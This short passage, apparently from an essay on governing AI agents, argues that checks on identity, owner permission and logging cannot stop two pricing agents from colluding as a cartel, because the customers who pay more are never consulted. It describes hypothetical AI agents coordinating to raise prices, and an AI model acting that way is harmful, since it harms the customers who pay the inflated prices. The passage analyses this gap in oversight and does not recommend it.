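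Checking each agent's permission also does not stop a cartel. Two pricing agents could prove who they are, show that their owners let them set prices, and keep a perfect record of every step. Their owners would happily authorise the cluster, but nobody would ask the customers who pay the higher prices.
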